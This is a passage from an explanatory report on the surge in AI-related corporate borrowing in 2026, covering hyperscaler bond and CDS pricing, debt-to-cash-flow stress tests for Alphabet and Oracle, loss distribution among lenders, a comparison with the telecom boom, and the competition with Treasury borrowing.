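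Supply explains October less well, because spreads widened then after several weeks of few new bonds. Investors may have been preparing for the bond sales they expected after the results. Supply is also a weaker explanation for CDS prices, because a CDS is insurance, and bond buyers don't have to absorb more of it when a company borrows. New bonds could still raise CDS prices if dealers buy protection on the ones they haven't sold, but Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story* found that such hedging did not cause the rise.

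Corporate bond supply and Treasury yields also affect each other. Researchers at AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, found that announcements of hyperscaler bond sales raised ten-year Treasury yields by nearly 4 basis points, Newsroom America reported in November. Investors with a fixed sum to put into long bonds may sell Treasuries to buy Alphabet's bonds. AI borrowing may therefore have caused some of the rise in Treasury yields.

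Fear of default best explains the fall in the price of Oracle's and CoreWeave's debt. Their debt fell much further than that of stronger companies facing the same surge in bond supply and the same Treasury yields, and Oracle's fell again on news about OpenAI's revenue. By late October, the CDS of Broadcom and SpaceX had also reached prices more typical of junk borrowers, according to 金融界's (JRJ's) *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) ("AI borrowing surges, and Wall Street's credit market fears it can't cope"). For Alphabet and Amazon, the supply of new bonds is a more convincing explanation, since investors kept buying their bonds in large amounts for a modest extra yield.

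Meta seems to be somewhere in between. It paid 1.4 times Alphabet's spread in the same currency and the same week, so neither the general supply of AI bonds nor the level of interest rates can explain the difference. Investors evidently saw more risk in Meta itself, but they still ordered almost six times as many bonds as it wanted to sell.

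## Could the companies fail to repay, and who would lose?

Oracle and Alphabet owe similar amounts, but fear of default has hurt Oracle's debt much more because Oracle earns less. Rating agencies often divide a company's debt by its EBITDA, its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the gradual write-off of assets such as patents). A ratio of two means the company owes two years of these earnings. The lower the ratio, the further earnings can fall before lenders need to worry.

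Alphabet owed about $100 billion in June and sold another $28.7 billion of notes over the summer, so it probably owed nearly $130 billion by the end of September. That is about 0.7 times its annual operating profit plus depreciation, which was about $190 billion at the second quarter's rate. In June it held about $155 billion of cash, bonds and similar investments, more than its entire debt.

Oracle had $117.7 billion of long-term debt at the end of August (Thoelcke, 2026, *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*). Its operations bring in about $32 billion of cash a year, and its capex is $55.7 billion (Tiarsmith, 2026, *AI Companies' Debt Now Equals 68% of New Long-Term U.S. Treasury Borrowing*). Its debt is therefore about 3.7 times its operating cash flow. Alphabet's ratio is still about 0.7, because its operating cash flow was about $180 billion over the year to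 September.

Oracle's most recent quarter was much better than the yearly figure suggests. Free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion after $28.5 billion of capex, so operations must have brought in about $23 billion in three months. A large advance payment from a customer can produce a quarter like that, so multiplying it by four would be rash. Adding the whole $23 billion to the yearly figure, which is generous, would lower Oracle's ratio to 2.1.

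Microsoft sold no bonds in 2026. Amazon sold about $99 billion, but a year's interest on that at 5% would equal only about 11 days of its third-quarter operating cash flow. Tiarsmith notes that few of the hyperscalers' bonds fall due soon. This protects the companies because a borrower usually defaults when it has to repay a large debt and nobody will lend it the money.

In July, Moody's still considered most of these companies' credit metrics very strong despite the change in their balance sheets, Axios reported. But S&P has had a negative outlook on Meta since October, which means it thinks the change could lead to a lower rating.

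### If earnings fell by a third

If a company's earnings fall by a third while its debt rises by half, its ratio of debt to earnings becomes 2.25 times what it was (1.5 divided by two thirds). The table applies this calculation to both companies, using operating cash flow as the measure of earnings.

| | Alphabet now | Alphabet under stress | Oracle now | Oracle under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
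| Debt | $130 billion | $195 billion | $118 billion | $177 billion |
| Yearly operating cash flow | $180 billion | $120 billion | $32 billion | $21 billion |
| Debt ratio | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 8.3 |

An agency might lower Alphabet's rating by a step or two, but a company that owes less than two years of cash flow and has large savings would be very unlikely to fall into junk. To reach roughly Oracle's present ratio, Alphabet would have to triple its debt and also lose a third of its cash flow. (Its debt more than quadrupled in the year to June, so a rise of a half is a mild assumption.)

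Oracle would be in much more trouble. Its ratio would rise to 8.3, or to 4.8 even on the generous reading of its latest quarter. At 8.3, an agency would find it very hard to justify an investment-grade rating, especially if Oracle were still spending more than it brought in. If Oracle lost that rating, funds and insurers with limits on how much junk debt they may own would have to sell some of its bonds, just when it needed to sell new ones.

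Oracle could probably still pay its interest. Its interest expense was $1.4 billion in the latest quarter, or $5.6 billion a year, and its operations bring in about $38 billion a year before interest. Under stress, that cash flow would fall to about $25 billion. If Oracle borrowed the extra $59 billion at 8.47%, the yield on its 2031 bonds in early December, its yearly interest would rise to about $10.6 billion. The $25 billion would cover that more than twice.

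A downgrade is therefore more likely than a missed payment under this stress. For Oracle to default, something else would probably have to go wrong, such as lenders refusing to refinance its old bonds or OpenAI failing to pay for data centres that Oracle has promised to rent. The calculation leaves out those rental commitments, which make Oracle's position weaker than it looks from its debt alone.

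### How quickly could they stop building?

A hyperscaler whose earnings fall can cut its capex. Its existing data centres would keep bringing in revenue, at least until their chips became outdated. Under the stress above, Alphabet would have $120 billion of operating cash flow to cover $200 billion of planned capex. Cutting that capex by 40% would end its need to borrow for data centres.

Signed contracts slow this down. If a company plans to spend $100 billion next year and has already ordered $70 billion of equipment, it can cancel only the other $30 billion. If $10 billion of rent begins that year on data centres it leased earlier, its cash position improves by only $20 billion. It can cut much more the following year, because it has ordered less of that year's equipment, but it still has to pay the rent.

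In June, Alphabet had $200.7 billion in short-term commitments, about as much as it plans to spend on capex in all of 2026. Not all of the commitments are for data centres, so the company could cut part of its building plans, but it would struggle to make a large cut within a few months.

Guarantees add to a company's costs when its business is already bad. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Nvidia's largest guarantee is for up to $105 billion, at SB Energy's campus in Ohio. Nvidia has to pay if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years. If a tenant did fail, Nvidia would probably be selling fewer chips too.

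Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's $3 trillion total of commitments from the seven companies' filings and found that only about 4% are guarantees for other companies, while most are the companies' own leases and orders. This eases concern about a chain of failures, because one company's collapse would trigger only a small part of the $3 trillion. But the companies have to pay for their own leases and orders whether or not anyone else fails, which limits their flexibility.

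Cutting capex protects a hyperscaler's lenders but hurts its suppliers. If Alphabet cancels $80 billion of spending, makers of chips, memory and cooling equipment lose most of that amount in sales. Some of these suppliers have also borrowed, so the cut can make their debt riskier.

### Room for another $1.7 trillion?

In August, JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers could issue about $1.7 trillion more high-grade debt before investors worried about owning too much of it, ANI reported. The bank assumes that insurers can still buy more before reaching their limits for individual borrowers and that demand for hyperscalers' debt stays strong. It also argues that the high-grade market is much less concentrated than in earlier credit cycles. ANI did not report how concentrated the market would have to become before investors objected.

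The estimate is of how much debt investors would buy, not how much the companies could safely repay. JPMorgan also earns fees from arranging bond sales, so it benefits from more of them.

The big technology companies already have close to $800 billion of recorded debt, so borrowing another $1.7 trillion would bring the total to about $2.5 trillion. Wood's May projection implies about $760 billion of operating cash flow for the four hyperscalers in 2026, and Oracle adds $32 billion. By this rough calculation, the group would owe a little over three times its annual operating cash flow, not far below Oracle's present ratio. At 5%, interest on the new debt alone would be $85 billion a year.

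Borrowing $1.7 trillion would take about four years at the $420 billion a year that Goldman Sachs expected for 2027, and earnings could grow in that time. If cash flow grew by 13% a year, as Alphabet's did in the first nine months of 2026, the ratio would end up at about two. If cash flow didn't grow, the rating agencies would probably lower some ratings before all the debt was sold, and some of the remaining debt might no longer be high-grade.

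### Who would take the losses?

Many people own hyperscaler debt through a bond fund or a pension without having chosen to. In August 2026 hyperscalers made up 4.8% of the main US investment-grade bond index, so someone with $10,000 in a fund that tracks the index had lent them about $480. If all those bonds lost a tenth of their value, the investor would lose about $48. A pension fund could lose considerably more, because it may also own the companies' shares and have money in private credit funds that lend to data centre developers.

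Lenders to individual data centres face more risk. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed's November report says high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of this debt. A business development company is a US investment company that lends mainly to smaller businesses, often with money from individual savers.

Who loses depends on the order in which lenders are repaid. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, of which its owners put in $2 billion, junior lenders $2 billion and senior lenders $6 billion. If the tenant leaves and the building and its chips sell for $7 billion, the senior lenders get all their money back, the junior lenders lose half of theirs, and the owners lose everything. If they sell for $5 billion, the junior lenders also lose everything and the senior lenders lose $1 billion. If a hyperscaler has guaranteed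 the building's value, its shareholders bear some or all of these losses instead.

Some funds that hold risky loans were already under strain in the autumn. According to 樊, the Fed found that prices of business development companies had fallen, that investors were withdrawing more money than they put in, and that the funds were still limiting withdrawals. Those limits mean a fund doesn't have to sell its loans in a hurry, but savers may be unable to get their money out when they most want it.

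The Fed estimates that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the AI boom. According to EconoTimes, the figure covers large technology firms, data centre developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities. Some of these borrowers are very safe and others are very risky. A utility that supplies a data centre, for example, usually has many other customers. If a tenth of the borrowers by value defaulted and the banks recovered 60% of what they were owed, the banks would lose about $40 billion, or 4% of their exposure.

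Banks' exposure to private credit vehicles is the hardest to judge. A bank may lend to a fund that lends to a developer. The fund's investors absorb the first losses, so the bank is safer than if it had lent to the developer directly. But a bank that lends to the developer, the fund and the local utility could find all three in difficulty for the same reason.

The Fed nevertheless called the banking system sound and resilient. Banks reported near-record levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. But they had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, and those losses would grow if long-term interest rates rose further.

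### How worried are people in the markets?

In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in September and October, 87% of contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms named AI as a risk to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. The figure in the May report was 50%, from a survey in March and April, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*.

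The increase is large, but the samples are small: about 20 of 23 people in the autumn and 10 of 20 in the spring. Some of their answers about AI concerned high share prices or cyberattacks carried out with AI rather than debt, 樊 reports. The 87% therefore isn't the share of professionals who expect hyperscalers, or anyone else, to default on AI debt. A fall in the prices of risky assets came next, at 52%.

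### The telecom boom

The Fed compared data centre construction with the telecom boom that began in the 1990s. Investment may soon run at a faster pace than it did then, according to 樊.

Telephone and network companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Qwest borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow fast enough for them to repay the loans. Equipment makers including Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their products. According to Thoelcke, the companies had built far more capacity than customers would pay for, and they cut prices to fill it. Revenue fell short of interest bills, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Orders for new equipment then dried up.

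Shareholders lost heavily even in suppliers that survived. Between the start of 2000 and the end of 2002, shares in the network equipment maker Cisco fell 76% and those in the fibre maker Corning fell 92%. Both companies eventually recovered. Investors who, like Wood, prefer the suppliers' shares to the hyperscalers' could also lose heavily.

The parallels are clearest among the weaker companies. Nvidia's guarantees and Broadcom's loans to Anthropic resemble the telecom suppliers' lending to their own customers. Thoelcke thinks CoreWeave's and Oracle's balance sheets are the most like those of the telecom borrowers. CoreWeave has $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, so if its assets lost even 5% of their value, it would owe more than it owned. Some of those liabilities are advance payments from customers, which CoreWeave owes in computing power rather than money. It could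 also keep paying its debts as long as customers kept paying their bills.

Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft are much less like WorldCom, because they have large businesses that don't depend on the new data centres. The Fed noted that until this year, hyperscalers' strong cash flows had reduced their need to borrow. Every quarter in which capex exceeds operating cash flow weakens their finances a little, though it would take several years to bring Alphabet anywhere near the telecom companies' position.

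Cloud companies in late 2026 also had more orders than they could fill, whereas telecom companies had cable with no traffic on it. If demand weakens, lenders whose loans depend on AI equipment could do worse than those who financed fibre. Unused fibre could remain usable for years until traffic caught up, but an AI chip left idle for five years may be worth almost nothing.

### How trouble could spread

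The Bank of England is more concerned about how losses could spread between markets than about whether any one company defaults. AI companies now raise money through bonds, bank loans, private credit and shares, often with several companies supporting the same project. Bad news about AI revenue could therefore affect all these markets at once.

Investors who have borrowed money can spread the losses further. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and $400 million of loans, and puts half of the total in AI shares and half in government bonds. If the shares fall by 20%, the fund loses $50 million, which is half of its own money. It now owns $450 million of assets, or nine times its own money instead of five. To get back to five times, it has to sell $200 million of assets. It may well choose the government bonds, because they are easier to sell quickly. A loss on AI shares would then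 push up a government's borrowing costs, although nothing about the government has changed.

The effect was weak when markets fell in November. Morningstar reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a week, and that prices then partly recovered. The Bank of England found that hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. It concluded that the UK financial system had been resilient.

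That evidence is encouraging, but the fall soon partly reversed and no large AI borrower defaulted during it. The Bank warned that a more severe shock could force investors to sell government bonds. Something similar has already happened for reasons unrelated to AI, when hedge funds reduced their debts and helped push up French government bond yields, with little effect on British ones. According to the Fed, hedge funds' borrowing relative to their own money has reached its highest level since records began in 2013.

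Uncertainty about who would lose can cause selling. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that complex financing makes it harder for investors to see who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). An investor who can't tell which fund lent to a failing developer may withdraw from all of them, including those that made no such loans. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, thought disappointing returns on AI could set off a large fall in share prices, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

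Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that the Fed's staff had begun to model several possible outcomes, from an AI-led growth boom to a disappointment.

### Competing with governments for money

AI borrowing can raise costs for other borrowers even if every company repays on time. Hyperscalers and governments sell long-term bonds to many of the same pension funds and insurers, so heavy AI borrowing can push up government yields. Many mortgage rates follow those yields, so households can pay more too.

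Michael Cembalest, who chairs market and investment strategy at JPMorgan, has estimated the scale of this competition. In September he calculated that the five hyperscalers and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion of debt so far in 2026, including debt from SPVs whose leases they back. He estimated that $303 billion of this was long-term debt, equal to about 68% of the US Treasury's new long-term borrowing that year.

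The 68% figure means that for every $100 of new long-term borrowing by the Treasury, the six companies borrowed about $68. Their share of the combined $168 was about 40%. Dividing the companies' $303 billion by 0.68 gives about $446 billion of long-term Treasury borrowing. Including the Treasury's shorter-term debt would make the companies' share smaller.

Cembalest's $303 billion is in "10-year equivalents", which count each bond according to how much its price moves when interest rates change. A thirty-year bond's price moves roughly twice as much as a ten-year bond's, so $1 billion of thirty-year bonds counts as about $2 billion. This is a sensible way to measure how much the debt competes with other long bonds, because an investor who buys a thirty-year bond takes on about twice as much interest-rate risk and has less room for others. But it also means that the $17 billion difference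 between $303 billion and $320 billion isn't the amount of short-term debt the companies issued.

Goldman Sachs's count of about $300 billion of AI-related debt, cited by Tiarsmith, supports JPMorgan's view of how much the companies borrowed but doesn't test the comparison with the Treasury. Tiarsmith therefore overstates the agreement by writing that Goldman confirmed the finding.

Long maturities protect the companies from having to refinance soon, but they also make the competition for investors' money harder. Banks repay old bonds every year, and investors can put that money into the banks' new ones. Hyperscalers repay very little, so investors have to find new money for almost every bond they sell. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman, calls 2027 the real test. He suggests hyperscalers and chip companies could sell about $340 billion of ordinary bonds that year, not counting any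 separate financing for data centres and chips.

The Bank of England similarly says that AI companies, counting chipmakers and data centre operators, are borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including Britain's. It thinks demand for money to build data centres may be raising real (after-inflation) interest rates around the world.

AI's share of the rise in yields is much less certain. Conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices and expected central bank rates, and the Bank considers this the main reason for higher yields in Britain. Investors also worry about government debt. Researchers at AMRO estimate that announcements of hyperscaler bond sales raised ten-year Treasury yields by nearly 4 basis points, which suggests a modest effect. If that increase lasted and passed fully into mortgage rates, someone borrowing $400,000 would pay about $160 more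 a year.

Higher yields also leave governments less room to respond to a crisis. If the AI boom ended badly, they might want to borrow to support the economy when their existing debts already cost more, partly because of the borrowing that paid for the boom.
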